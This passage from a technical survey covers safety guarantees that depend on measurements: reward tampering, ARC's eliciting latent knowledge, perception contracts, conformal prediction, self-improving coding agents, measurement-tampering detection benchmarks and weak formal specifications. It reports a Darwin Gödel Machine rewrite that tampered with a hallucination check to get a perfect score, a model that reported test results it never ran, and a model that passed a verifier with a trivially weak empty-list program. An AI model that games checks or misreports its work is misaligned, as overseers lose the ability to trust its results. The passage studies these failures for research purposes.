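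The other remedy, which they credit to Hibbard, computes the reward from the agent's belief state, the internal summary of its history that it uses to predict readings. With the planning rule from the third row of the table, the agent has no incentive to alter the predictive model that produces these beliefs, as long as the reward function is fixed and the model does not affect the world directly. In the grid, the readings are accurate at first, and the agent can later restore their accuracy, so a model trained to predict readings does better if it tracks the real diamonds. Tracking them would not improve its predictions if no future reading could reveal where the diamonds are.

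Under the stated assumptions, combining this remedy with a safe design for the reward function removes both incentives. This guarantee concerns what the agent stands to gain. It does not ensure that the reward function describes a good outcome, which Everitt and colleagues leave as a separate problem.

The reward function must also interpret the belief state correctly. One model might store 90% confidence in "the tank is full" as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and another might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first would encourage the opposite behaviour with the second. Somebody can look up the convention for a pair of numbers, but a large neural network has no such convention.

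### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is about interpreting a model's beliefs. In its main example, as summarised in *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, a diamond lies in a vault with cameras and automated defences. A program called the predictor receives the video and a plan for operating the defences, and predicts the later video. A planner then searches for plans after which the predicted video still shows the diamond.

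Some of these plans keep the diamond safe. In others, somebody places a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. Both kinds of plan produce the same predicted video, so a planner that relies on the video has no reason to prefer the plans that keep the diamond safe. The predictor may still represent the difference internally, since it has to compute what a plan does to predict the video.

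The predictor may contain the information needed to recover the state, but in a form that people cannot read, whereas in the example of the tank with the stuck gauge that information was missing, so no rule could recover the state. The problem is to train a "reporter" that answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" according to the information in the predictor.

Two very different reporters would do equally well under the obvious method, training on cases where people know the answer. A translator reports what the predictor represents about the diamond, while an imitator reports what a person watching the video would believe. If the predictor has followed events correctly, the two reporters answer as follows.

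| Case | Diamond in the vault? | Video shows a diamond? | Translator | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thief in plain view | No | No | No | No |
| Screen in front of the camera | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The first two cases cannot distinguish the reporters. The third could, but only if the people labelling the data notice the screen. If the screen deceives them, they label the case "yes", and training favours the imitator. Better-equipped people would catch more tricks, but the two reporters would still agree on every case those people judged correctly. The imitator corresponds to Cohen's proximal model because its answers depend on what reaches the observer, not on the diamond.

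In the talk *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which has the same title as the report, Christiano argues that even a partial solution would be valuable. He thinks a method that worked only where there is little doubt about what a model knows, or how to describe it to a person, would provide much of what is needed to deploy powerful AI safely. The LessWrong entry *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes the general problem as open.

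ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the report, describes an approach that is meant to avoid translating the predictor's beliefs. Researchers start from cases where the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault, and treat this as the normal reason. When the predictor forecasts another image of the diamond, they ask whether it does so for the normal reason or for a different one, such as tampering. This requires a precise account of when two predictions have the same reason, and ARC presents the approach as an informal research plan, with no guarantee. The approach also depends on the starting cases, so if the stone in the vault was a fake all along, the fake's continued presence is the normal reason and the method raises no alarm.

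## Testing learned perception to support a proof

Nobody yet has a reliable way to read a predictor's beliefs about a diamond, but many machines use networks with a much simpler output. A network in a car might turn a camera image into a single number, the car's distance from the centre of its lane, which engineers can check with a tape measure. The proofs about tanks and robots all needed a sensing assumption, such as "the gauge errs by at most 2 litres". Manufacturers print such limits on a gauge's data sheet, but users of a neural network have to find them by testing.

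### How much error the controller can tolerate

Testers first need to know how accurate the network has to be. In 2023 Astorga, Hsieh, Madhusudan and Mitra proposed specifying this with a "perception contract", which lists the readings that would be safe in each state. Engineers derive the contract from the controller and the physics, then test whether the network's output stays within it. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies the idea to landing an aircraft by camera.

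Suppose a car must stay within 1 metre of the centre of its lane. Let x be its true offset in metres, positive to the right, and y the network's estimate of x. At each step the controller steers back by half the estimate, so the next offset is x − y/2. This lies between −1 and 1 exactly when

2x − 2 ≤ y ≤ 2x + 2.

At the centre of the lane, the estimate can safely be wrong by up to 2 metres in either direction. At the right edge, where x = 1, any estimate from 0 to 4 is safe, so the network can overestimate the offset by up to 3 metres but underestimate it by only 1. A single error limit for all states would have to be 1 metre, and a network could fail that test because of harmless errors.

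Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give the general definition. Let R be a set of safe states that the controller never leaves if its perception is perfect. In state x and conditions e, such as fog, the network outputs h(x, e). The controller turns a reading y into the command g(y), and f gives the next state. A contract M assigns a set of readings M(x) to each state and must have two properties:

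- *correctness*: for every x in R and every y in M(x), the next state f(x, g(y)) is in R;
- *conformance*: for every x in R and all the conditions e under consideration, h(x, e) is in M(x).

If correctness and conformance both hold, a system that starts in R stays there. Correctness is a mathematical property that a program can prove. Conformance, the sensing assumption, concerns a camera, a network and the weather, so researchers check it on samples. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares the method to driving with a speedometer that is never off by more than 5 miles per hour, where a driver can avoid speeding by keeping the needle 5 below the limit.

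Miao and colleagues also use contracts while the car is driving. The car's software has no access to the true state x, so it cannot look up M(x). Instead, it uses the reading y to find the set of all states in which y would be allowed, and the controller acts as if the car were in the riskiest of them. Miao and colleagues learned these sets from about 5,000 pairs of true states and readings.

They tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA, on 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. The car had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead.

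| What the controller receives | Safe runs out of 54 |
|---|---|
| The true state | 54 |
| The networks' estimates | 9, all in clear weather |
| The riskiest state that fits the estimates | 42 |

The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe runs safe and lengthened those 33 by only 2.8% on average. Miao and colleagues found that the true state had fallen outside the computed set in each of the 12 remaining failures. These failures don't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the set contains the true state. On new data the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, which is too low for a car that takes several readings a second.

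Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, compute the weakest assumption about a network under which a taxiing aircraft stays safe. This assumption excludes only sequences of estimates that could lead to an error. A monitor cannot enforce it because it depends on the aircraft's actual position as well as the estimated one, so they derive a stricter version that depends only on estimates.

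### Barrier functions with a margin for error

A control barrier function keeps a system safe by limiting how quickly it may approach danger. The function is positive in safe states and zero at their boundary, and the controller may only choose actions that keep the function's value from falling too fast.

For the tank with a limit of 100 litres, the barrier function can be the remaining room, 100 − x. Suppose the controller may fill at most half of that room each time it opens the inlet, so that some always remains. If the gauge is exact and reads 90, the controller may add up to 5 litres. If the same reading could be off by 2 litres, the tank might already hold 92, so the controller may add at most 4.

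*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) brought this kind of margin to learned perception. A follow-up, *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), combined the margin with a method that always keeps a fallback manoeuvre available. In *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022), the estimator outputs a set of possible states, and the theorem assumes that this set always contains the true state. A barrier function relies on an error limit that has to be established separately.

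### A table of mistakes in place of the camera

A contract that a network sometimes breaks does not give the risk of an accident. To estimate that risk, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) replaced the camera and the network with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network gives each answer in each true state. The paper studied TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway from camera images. This is the table for heading, from 11,108 images.

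| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (7,035 images) | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left (2,101 images) | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right (1,972 images) | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The table shows the network's mistakes, and a model of the controller and the aircraft shows their consequences. Suppose the aircraft is heading right and the network reports left, as it does 10.7% of the time. If the network also places the aircraft on the centre line, the controller turns it further right. In the model, this takes the heading past the 35-degree limit, which counts as a failure. The program PRISM combines all such steps to calculate the probability that, within a given number of steps, the aircraft turns too far or strays more than 8 metres from the centre line.

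The method works for a network of any size because the calculation uses only the table. It assumes that the images are independent samples of the conditions in which the camera will be used, and that these conditions do not change. The model also treats errors at different steps as independent, so the probability of three reports of "straight" in a row while the aircraft heads right is 0.377³, or about 5%. If the same glare on the taxiway causes all three, the probability could be as high as 38%.

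The percentages are estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for the final result, but within two hours of computing they could do this for no more than four steps of taxiing. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, put the intervals into the model instead. They studied a car that brakes once a network detects an obstacle, and built the model of the network as follows.

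1. They divided the distance to the obstacle into bins.
2. For each bin, they computed a confidence interval for the probability of detection. If the network detects the obstacle in 180 of 200 images, for example, a 95% interval runs from about 85% to 94%.
3. They widened the interval, because detection is usually easier at the near end of a bin than at the far end. If a curve fitted to all the data changes by 6 percentage points across the bin, the interval becomes 79% to 100%.

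PRISM then computes the lowest and highest probability of a safe stop that these intervals allow. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the true probability lies between the two with high confidence if step 3 widens each interval enough. They leave that premise to future work but report that it largely held in their tests.

In CARLA they collected 181,000 images from a car that drove towards the obstacle at 6 metres per second. They then ran the braking system 500 times from 20 metres per second, and the car crashed 330 times. The probability of a safe stop was therefore about 34%, with a 95% interval of 30% to 38%. The model's range contained this interval for every bin width they tried. An earlier method that used single probabilities instead of intervals failed for every bin width, and leaving out step 3 worked only with small bins. The car moved much faster in the braking runs than when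 it collected the images, so the runs were also a modest test of the assumption that detection depends only on distance. The model's ranges were wide when the bins were large, so a correct range may not be very informative.

A single table can also average over conditions in which the network performs differently. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, sorted the TaxiNet images into bright and dark. The network got the heading right in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They made a table for each condition and computed the worst-case probability of an error over two periods of 20 steps, for an aircraft at least 90% likely to start on the centre line and pointing straight ahead.

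| Light in the two periods | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| One table for all images (the baseline) | 0.307 |

The baseline figure is ten times too high for an aircraft that taxis only in bright light and too low for any sequence that includes a dark period, but neither error can be detected from the combined table.

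Watson and colleagues also prove a rule for conditions that change in an unknown order. Suppose some requirement on the aircraft's likely position holds at the start of a period. Suppose also that, whatever the light, the chance of an error in that period is at most ε, and the requirement holds again at the end if no error occurs. The chance of an error over k periods is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, whatever order the conditions come in. With ε = 0.03 and ten periods, this bound is 26%. The rule covers only conditions on the designers' list, so it does not cover a fog for which they have no images.

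### Conformal prediction

The closed-loop proofs about robots and aircraft use a limit on the error rather than a table of mistakes. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for calculating such a limit from a list of measured errors, without assuming anything about the shape of their distribution.

Suppose engineers measure a network's error in 99 situations where they know the true state. They want a limit that the next error will exceed at most 5% of the time. They sort the 99 errors and take the 95th smallest. In general, with N errors and a target of α, they take the k-th smallest, where

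k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

Here k is 100 × 0.95 = 95. The proof is short.

1. Add the next error to the 99 measured ones, which makes 100.
2. If the next error is of the same kind as the rest, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in order of size.
3. It is larger than the 95th smallest measured error only if it takes one of the places from 96 to 100. The probability of this is 5 in 100.

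The second step relies on *exchangeability*, which means that the 100 errors were equally likely to occur in any order. Independent measurements under the same conditions have exchangeable errors. If engineers measure the first 99 errors on dry roads and the last one in snow, the errors are not exchangeable and the theorem does not apply. Exchangeability is the sensing assumption here, and it is weaker than "the error never exceeds 2 litres" because nobody has to know the largest possible error.

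The 5% is an average over the lists of 99 errors that the engineers might have collected. With independent measurements, about one list in forty gives a limit that new errors exceed more than 10% of the time. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore uses two numbers, the chance α of exceeding the limit and the chance δ that the calibration data were misleading. The 5% is also an average over situations. If a tenth of all driving takes place in fog, a network's errors could exceed the limit 1% of the time in clear air and 41% of the time in fog, and the overall figure would still be 5%.

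### From one reading to a whole run

A proof about a car has to cover every reading on a journey. Adding up the risks of individual readings soon gives a bound too large to be useful, as it did for the runtime gate's range of possible states. With a 5% risk at each of 200 steps, the bound is 200 × 0.05 = 10, which is uninformative because no probability is more than 1.

Engineers who want a total risk of 5% over the 200 steps can instead demand a risk of 0.05/200 = 0.00025 at each step. With errors from 99 journeys, the formula gives k = 100 × 0.99975, which rounds up to 100. But there are only 99 errors at each step, so the method returns no finite limit. A finite limit would require at least 3,999 journeys, and with exactly that many, it would be the largest error measured at that step.

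A better method records only the largest error in each journey. Given 99 journeys, the 95th smallest of these errors is a limit that holds throughout the next journey with 95% probability. This method requires no adding up across steps, and the errors within a journey may depend on one another in any way. The drawback is that one bad stretch of road sets the limit for the entire journey.

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, reduce this problem by dividing the states into regions, each with its own error limit. For each run, they take the largest error in each region. They divide the total risk of 5% among the regions, so with seven regions they add up seven risks instead of one for every step. They use an optimisation program to set the boundaries so as to keep the limits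 small where the system spends most of its time. Another program then computes every state the system could reach if no error exceeds the limit for its region. They prove that the true state stays within these ranges for the whole run with a probability of at least 95%.

They compared their method with an earlier one that sets a separate, optimised limit for each time step. In the first test case, "Mountain Car", a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and a network estimates its position from an image. In the second, a model racing car takes a corner using laser measurements. The table shows the version of each method that gave the smallest ranges.

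| | Limits by region | Limits by time |
|---|---|---|
| **Mountain Car:** total width of the ranges | 4.360 | 5.508 |
| Test runs with all errors within the limits | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Computing time | 256 hours | 48 hours |
| **Racing car:** total area of the ranges | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Test runs with all errors within the limits | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Computing time | 213 hours | 196 hours |

The improvement for Mountain Car is considerable, but it took five times as much computing. With only two regions, the method did worse on this task than every version of the baseline. For the racing car, the two areas are nearly equal. The coverage figures come from 2,000 new runs per case and agree well with the theory. Geng and colleagues also blurred the Mountain Car images to test the method under conditions absent from the network's training data. But the calibration runs had the same blur as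 the test runs, so the experiment does not show what happens when conditions change after calibration.

Conformal prediction also works when a network chooses from a list of states. It then produces a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, instead of a limit on the error. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) combines such sets with a shield. Like the gate Wan and colleagues describe, the shield permits an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set.

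They tested this on a simulated taxiing task of up to 30 steps, with a small robot in place of the aircraft. The baseline was a shield that used only the network's single best guess. The new shield generally made failures less likely, but it sometimes left the robot stuck with no permitted action. With sets that contained the true state 95% of the time, the robot completed the task more often than with the baseline. At 99% and 99.5%, the sets were larger, and the robot got stuck so often that it completed the task less often than with the baseline.

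Risk adds up over time even when perception is perfect. Scarbro and colleagues prove that if each permitted action carries a risk of at most λ, and the robot never gets stuck, the chance of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ = 0.1, the strictest value in their experiments, and 30 steps, this bound is 96%.

### When the controller changes the conditions of the test

Conditions can change after calibration even if the weather does not, as when the new planner flies closer to the edge of the approach path. Suppose a tank's gauge is accurate to within 2 litres when the tank holds less than 80 litres, but foam near the top can make it read 6 litres too low above 90. Engineers calibrate the gauge with a controller that stops filling at 80 litres, and find an error limit of 2 litres. They then rely on this limit to prove that a new controller can safely fill the tank to 97 litres,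 but the limit does not hold at the levels where foam forms.

Scarbro and colleagues face this difficulty with their own shield. Their calibration data come from a robot without a shield, and adding the shield changes which states the robot visits. They therefore do not claim the safety guarantee they were aiming for. They suggest a possible remedy, which is to collect new data with the shield in place, recalibrate and repeat the process, but leave open whether this would establish the guarantee.

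*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) develops a procedure of this kind for controllers with barrier functions. A limit calibrated under one controller is not directly valid for the next, so the method adds an allowance for the change. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* does something similar for groups of agents, whose behaviour changes whenever they update their safety margins. The allowance requires a known bound on how much a change of controller can change the errors. In the tank example, such a bound is plausible for a controller that stops at 82 instead of 80, but to set one for a controller that stops at 97, the engineers would already have to know about the foam.

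*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), a paper from a different field, proves that coverage falls by at most ρ if the new distribution is within a total-variation distance ρ of the old one. With a target of 95% and ρ = 0.1, coverage is still at least 85%. But if the new controller spends all its time in states that the old one never visited, ρ is 1 and the theorem guarantees no coverage.

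Engineers who know how the conditions have changed can reweight their data. If a kind of state will be twice as common in use as in calibration, errors from that state count double. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reviews such methods, including some for changes that the controller itself causes. It reports that the weights are hard to compute in practice, particularly for high-dimensional data such as images. Reweighting also cannot help with the foam, because errors measured below 80 litres contain no information about it.

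All of these methods need the true state during calibration. Simulators supply it automatically, and the driving, racing and robot experiments all used them. On a real vehicle, somebody has to measure it with a better instrument. Quanta Magazine reported in January 2024 that the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing guarantees from perception contracts on a drone that lands on an aircraft carrier. Boeing planned to use them later that year to land an experimental aeroplane. According to Dragos Margineantu, Boeing's chief AI technologist, simulations had already shown better alignment with the runway, and determining how uncertain the estimates are would be one of the biggest challenges.

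## Experiments on systems judged by their own measurements

Engineers can check a camera's estimate of a runway against a better instrument's. A program that rewrites itself also needs to measure whether each new version is better, usually by a score on a set of test tasks. The score corresponds to the gauge reading, and the program's actual ability to the water.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's machine rewrites itself only when it finds a proof that the change is useful. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system. A new testing tool, for example, may help a coding agent in one setup and confuse it in another. They therefore replace the proof with a test on coding tasks.

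Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a short program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The model never changes, but the agent can rewrite the program around it. Each round has four steps.

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test tasks and proposes a new feature.
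3. It adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts some coding tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even with a lower score than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of bugs to fix in real Python projects, had risen from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The archive helped, since two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors had scored lower than their parents.

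The Polyglot search used only 50 tasks, and the score on those rose from 14% to 38%. That is a gain of 24 percentage points, compared with 16.5 on the full benchmark. Some drop of this kind is normal when a search picks the highest of many noisy scores, because the highest score is probably partly due to luck.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the final agents under conditions that the search had not used.

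| Test | First agent | Final agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench agent with a different model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench agent with another model (o3-mini) | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench agent on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot agent on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

These results are good evidence that the rewrites improved the agents' coding beyond one set of tasks. The design assumes that an agent with a higher coding score is better at rewriting itself. One successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search with a measure based on an agent's line of descendants, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

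Another experiment dealt with a fault in the language model, which sometimes wrote out the results of tests it had never run. Zhang and colleagues built an automatic check for this fault and ran the system for 150 rounds with the check's score as its goal. One agent reached 1.67 out of 2 by reducing the fault. Another still had the fault but reached a perfect 2 after only two rewrites, because one of them had interfered with the information the check relied on. The archive keeps every rewrite, so people could trace the perfect score to that change.

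Ranking the agents by score would have put the one with the unrepaired fault first. In the terms of Everitt and colleagues, this was input tampering. Their theory concerns agents that plan to obtain reward, but selection by score favors a rewrite that disables the check whatever led the model to write it. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the check's code from the agents, and report that such cases were more frequent when the code was visible.

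### Accepting a rewrite only with high confidence

The loss on Polyglot came partly from noise, which statistics can control. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, accept a rewrite only if a fresh test gives strong evidence that it is better. They define the utility of a version s as its average score,

U(s) = E[r(s, Z)],

where Z is a task drawn from a fixed distribution and r is the score on that task. The k-th candidate to reach this test gets a limit α_k on the chance of accepting it if it is no better than the current version. The limits for all tests, however many there are, must add up to at most δ. If δ is 0.05, for instance, the limits can be 0.05/(k(k + 1)), which gives 0.025, 0.0083, 0.0042 and so on. The chance of *ever* accepting a rewrite that does not raise U is then at most 5%.

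That 5% applies to the claim that every accepted rewrite has a higher expected score, by the chosen scoring rule, on the chosen distribution of tasks. The test data must be valid for the candidate under test, the system must install exactly the version it tested, and the scoring rule must stay the same. No rewrite may alter the evaluator, its data or the record of how much risk earlier tests have used. The rewrite that interfered with the check in the Darwin Gödel Machine would break this last condition.

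Wu and colleagues state that their method cannot fix a badly chosen objective. For example, the tank's gauge reads 6 litres too low once foam forms above 90 litres. If controllers score a point whenever the gauge reads between 90 and 95, a controller that holds the tank at 98 litres gets a steady reading of 92 and a perfect score, while one that holds it at 88 scores nothing. More samples would only increase confidence that the first controller is better.

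To count mistaken acceptances, the researchers needed a task where they knew U exactly. They chose a program that has seven possible settings and computes integrals of 36 known functions, and they calculated the success rate of every setting in advance. They then ran each acceptance rule 2,000 times, with 40 rounds in each run.

| Rule for accepting a change | Runs with a change that was no improvement | Final success rate | Comparisons per run |
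|---|---|---|---|
| Better on eight sampled tasks | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Also passes a test with a 5% error limit | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Also passes a test, with 5% shared among all tests | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

The extra test prevented mistakes but took about nine times as much computation. Splitting the 5% among all the tests brought no further benefit here. When the integrals had to be more accurate, even the first rule led to no mistakes.

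Wu and colleagues also trained an image classifier in two rounds. The system accepted the first candidate, which was right on 3,941 test images that the old version got wrong, and wrong on 954 that the old version got right. The second candidate had looked 0.4 percentage points better in development, but on the test images it was right on 401 that the old version got wrong, and wrong on 405 that the old version got right. If the two versions were equally good, a result at least that favourable to the new one would occur more than half the time, so the system kept the old one. The guarantee covers accuracy on one fixed pool of 49,968 images, not on photographs in general. In the paper's current version, Wu and colleagues no longer count some earlier results on other tasks as certified improvements, because the plotted error bounds do not support them.

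A strict limit on the chance of ever making a mistake can also block useful changes. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, instead limit the expected share of accepted changes that cause an unacceptable loss. They tested language-model agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools and workflows, on three benchmarks with two models. When the agents accepted any change with a higher validation score, an average of 45.6% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. Their method reduced this to 2.8%. The theorem assumes a limit on how much reusing the same validation tasks can inflate a candidate's score, and like the previous theorem it concerns expected scores.

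### Benchmarks for tampered measurements

Statistical tests do not close the other gap, between the expected score and what the score is meant to measure. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for studying this gap. Each item has a true outcome and several measurements of that outcome.

| Collection | True outcome | Measurements |
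|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A "diamond" is still in a list after a short program has run | The list's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and its printed contents |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story reaches its profit target | The bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records |
| Text properties | A text meets a condition that triggers three edits | Whether the edited text has three matching features |
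| Function correctness | A function does what its description asks | The results of 5 to 10 tests |

All the measurements can be positive even when the outcome is bad. For example, a function that should add two numbers but returns twice the first one passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. Roger and colleagues call such items fake positives, and they call an item a real positive if the outcome is good too.

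Each collection has a trusted part, with simple items whose measurements always match the outcome, and an untrusted part that includes fake positives. Researchers first train a language model to predict the measurements, then try to turn it into a detector of fake positives without using the true outcomes of untrusted items. As in the problem of the translator and the imitator, a detector could fit the trusted items equally well by recognising the outcome or by recognising positive measurements.

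Most of the methods use a probe, a simple classifier whose input is the model's internal activity.

- **Probing for evidence of tampering** uses items whose measurements disagree, which suggests that something interfered with some of them. The probe learns to tell these items from trusted ones. The hope is that it will also recognise interference that affected every measurement.
- **Probing after concept erasure** removes the part of the internal activity that best separates "all measurements positive" from the rest, then trains a probe on trusted items.
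- **Dirtiness probing** trains a probe to separate trusted positive items from untrusted ones, on the assumption that fake positives look stranger than real ones.
- **Exclusion fine-tuning** retrains the whole model but leaves some untrusted items out of part of the training, so that the model does not learn to use signs of tampering in its overall prediction.

The detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the diamond programs, all four methods beat the simple baselines, but the paper is inconsistent about whether they came close to a detector trained on the true outcomes. On the stories, the three probing methods beat the baselines but exclusion fine-tuning failed. Probing for evidence of tampering also helped with text properties. On function correctness, no method beat the simplest baselines.

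Roger and colleagues do not know whether the failures come from the methods or from the data. In two of the collections, failed tampering does not leave the strong evidence that the first method needs. The experiments also used fixed, artificial examples rather than a system trained to produce good measurements, so they do not show how the detectors would perform on a system under pressure to avoid detection.

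The online summary *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* gives a power plant as an example of where a good detector would help. An AI might buy and resell electricity instead of generating it, or hack the meters, but people can measure the plant's output in several ways. For research whose value appears only much later, people may have no reliable measurement to protect.

Progress since 2023 has been mixed. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) trains several classifiers that agree on the trusted items but disagree confidently on some new ones. In the tank example, one classifier might track the water level and another the gauge reading. If someone can supply a few true labels, these can identify the intended classifier. The method was competitive on the tampering benchmark without using any measurements from the untrusted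 part of the data.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when the question came with certain names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule with others, such as Bob. They then tested whether detectors trained on correct answers to easy questions could recognise the faulty rule on harder ones. One type of detector averaged 0.94 with one model but 0.79 with another, and no detector worked across all models and tasks.

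In the original version of this test, "Alice" marked every correct example. When Johnston and colleagues used 16 names of each kind, detection improved on only one task and got much worse on many. This suggests that the earlier scores partly measured how well a detector recognised a name.

### Verified code with weak specifications

A program can pass a formal verifier by meeting a specification that is weaker than its author intended, as in Smith's example of the program that always answers 1 and C. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which tests whether models can write programs with proofs, includes an example. The program should sort a list and remove duplicates. For every value x, the specification requires that

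x is in the result ⇔ (x is in the input, and x occurs exactly once in the result).

A language model submitted a program that always returns an empty list, along with a correct proof that it meets the stated condition. The condition holds because both of its sides are false for every x when the result is empty. The intended condition was that x is in the result exactly when it is in the input, with no value repeated. The result must also be in order.

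People had supplied that specification. When models write their own specifications, they often write weak ones. *Re:Form* (2025) trained models to write programs and specifications in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and analysed 115 failures.

- In 60 (52%), the specification was too weak. The program often passed the verifier, but its specification promised less than the reference one.
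- In 51 (44%), the verifier could not prove the specification.
- In 4 (3%), the specification was trivial.

These are shares of the failures, not of all verified programs, so they don't show how common weak specifications are. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) came closer to measuring that for assertions, which are conditions that a program checks as it runs. With prompting alone, the model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 0.63 for correctness but only 0.26 for completeness, because many of its assertions also held in faulty versions of the program. An example is the assertion that a list's length is at least zero.

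Models can also copy a program's mistake into its specification. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list but returns the first. "The result is in the list" is a weak specification that the faulty function meets. "The result is the first number" is a misled one, because it treats the fault as the requirement. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) counted both kinds among specifications that let incorrect programs pass. In two parts of the experiment, GPT-5.4-mini produced 38 misled specifications and 25 weak ones. Incorrect programs failed verification much more often than they passed, but only about a quarter of them received a well-formed specification that matched the requirement.

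This weakens the case for letting one model write both the program and its specification. The verifier confirms that the two agree, but they may agree because they contain the same mistake.

### How the researchers knew the truth

Finding any of these gaps required information beyond the measurement under test.

| Experiment | What stood for the truth | How the gap appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, false test results | Whether the model had really run the tests | People examined the rewrite |
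| Statistical Gödel machine, integrals | The success rate of every setting | Exact comparison |
| Tampering benchmarks | Outcome labels withheld from the detectors | Comparison with the labels |
| *Re:Form* | A reference specification | An automatic check of which specification was stronger |

Verification studies have other ways to find a weak specification. *VERINA* (2025) tests each specification on outputs known to be wrong, which catches only the errors that somebody thought to include. These tests exposed a condition written by o4-mini that allowed numbers with leading zeros, which the task forbade. For *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), at least two authors independently compared each model's output with the original, in case the model had proved an easier property. This careful reading takes time for every program.

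The labels for the true outcome in such experiments may themselves be measurements. For the stories and text properties, Roger and colleagues used GPT-4's answer to a direct question as the true outcome, and most of the measurements were also GPT-4's answers. A detector could match the labels and still be wrong wherever GPT-4 misread a text. The diamond programs avoid this problem because running the code shows what the list contains. But they come from 105 handwritten templates, and Roger and colleagues warn that a method may succeed on them by using patterns that more realistic cases lack. The researchers consider function correctness the only dataset close to a problem that developers would soon face, and their new methods did worse than the baselines on it.

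## Accident reports and a survey of published guarantees

In an experiment, researchers can hold back the true outcome and compare it with the measurements later. When a machine is in service, people sometimes learn only from an accident investigation that its readings did not match the world.

### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway at Warsaw and hit an embankment. One pilot and one passenger died. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw published the official account, *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw*, in 1994.

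An A320 has three ways to slow down on the ground. Spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift, thrust reversers direct the engines' thrust forwards, and the wheels have brakes. Spoilers and reversers can be disastrous in the air, so the aircraft's computers kept them shut until certain readings indicated a landing:

- The spoilers needed either compressed shock absorbers on both main landing gears, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or wheels turning faster than 72 knots on both.
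- The reversers needed compressed shock absorbers on both.
- The wheel brakes needed the wheels on both gears to turn faster than 0.8 times a reference speed that a computer worked out.

The pilots could not override the conditions for the spoilers and reversers.

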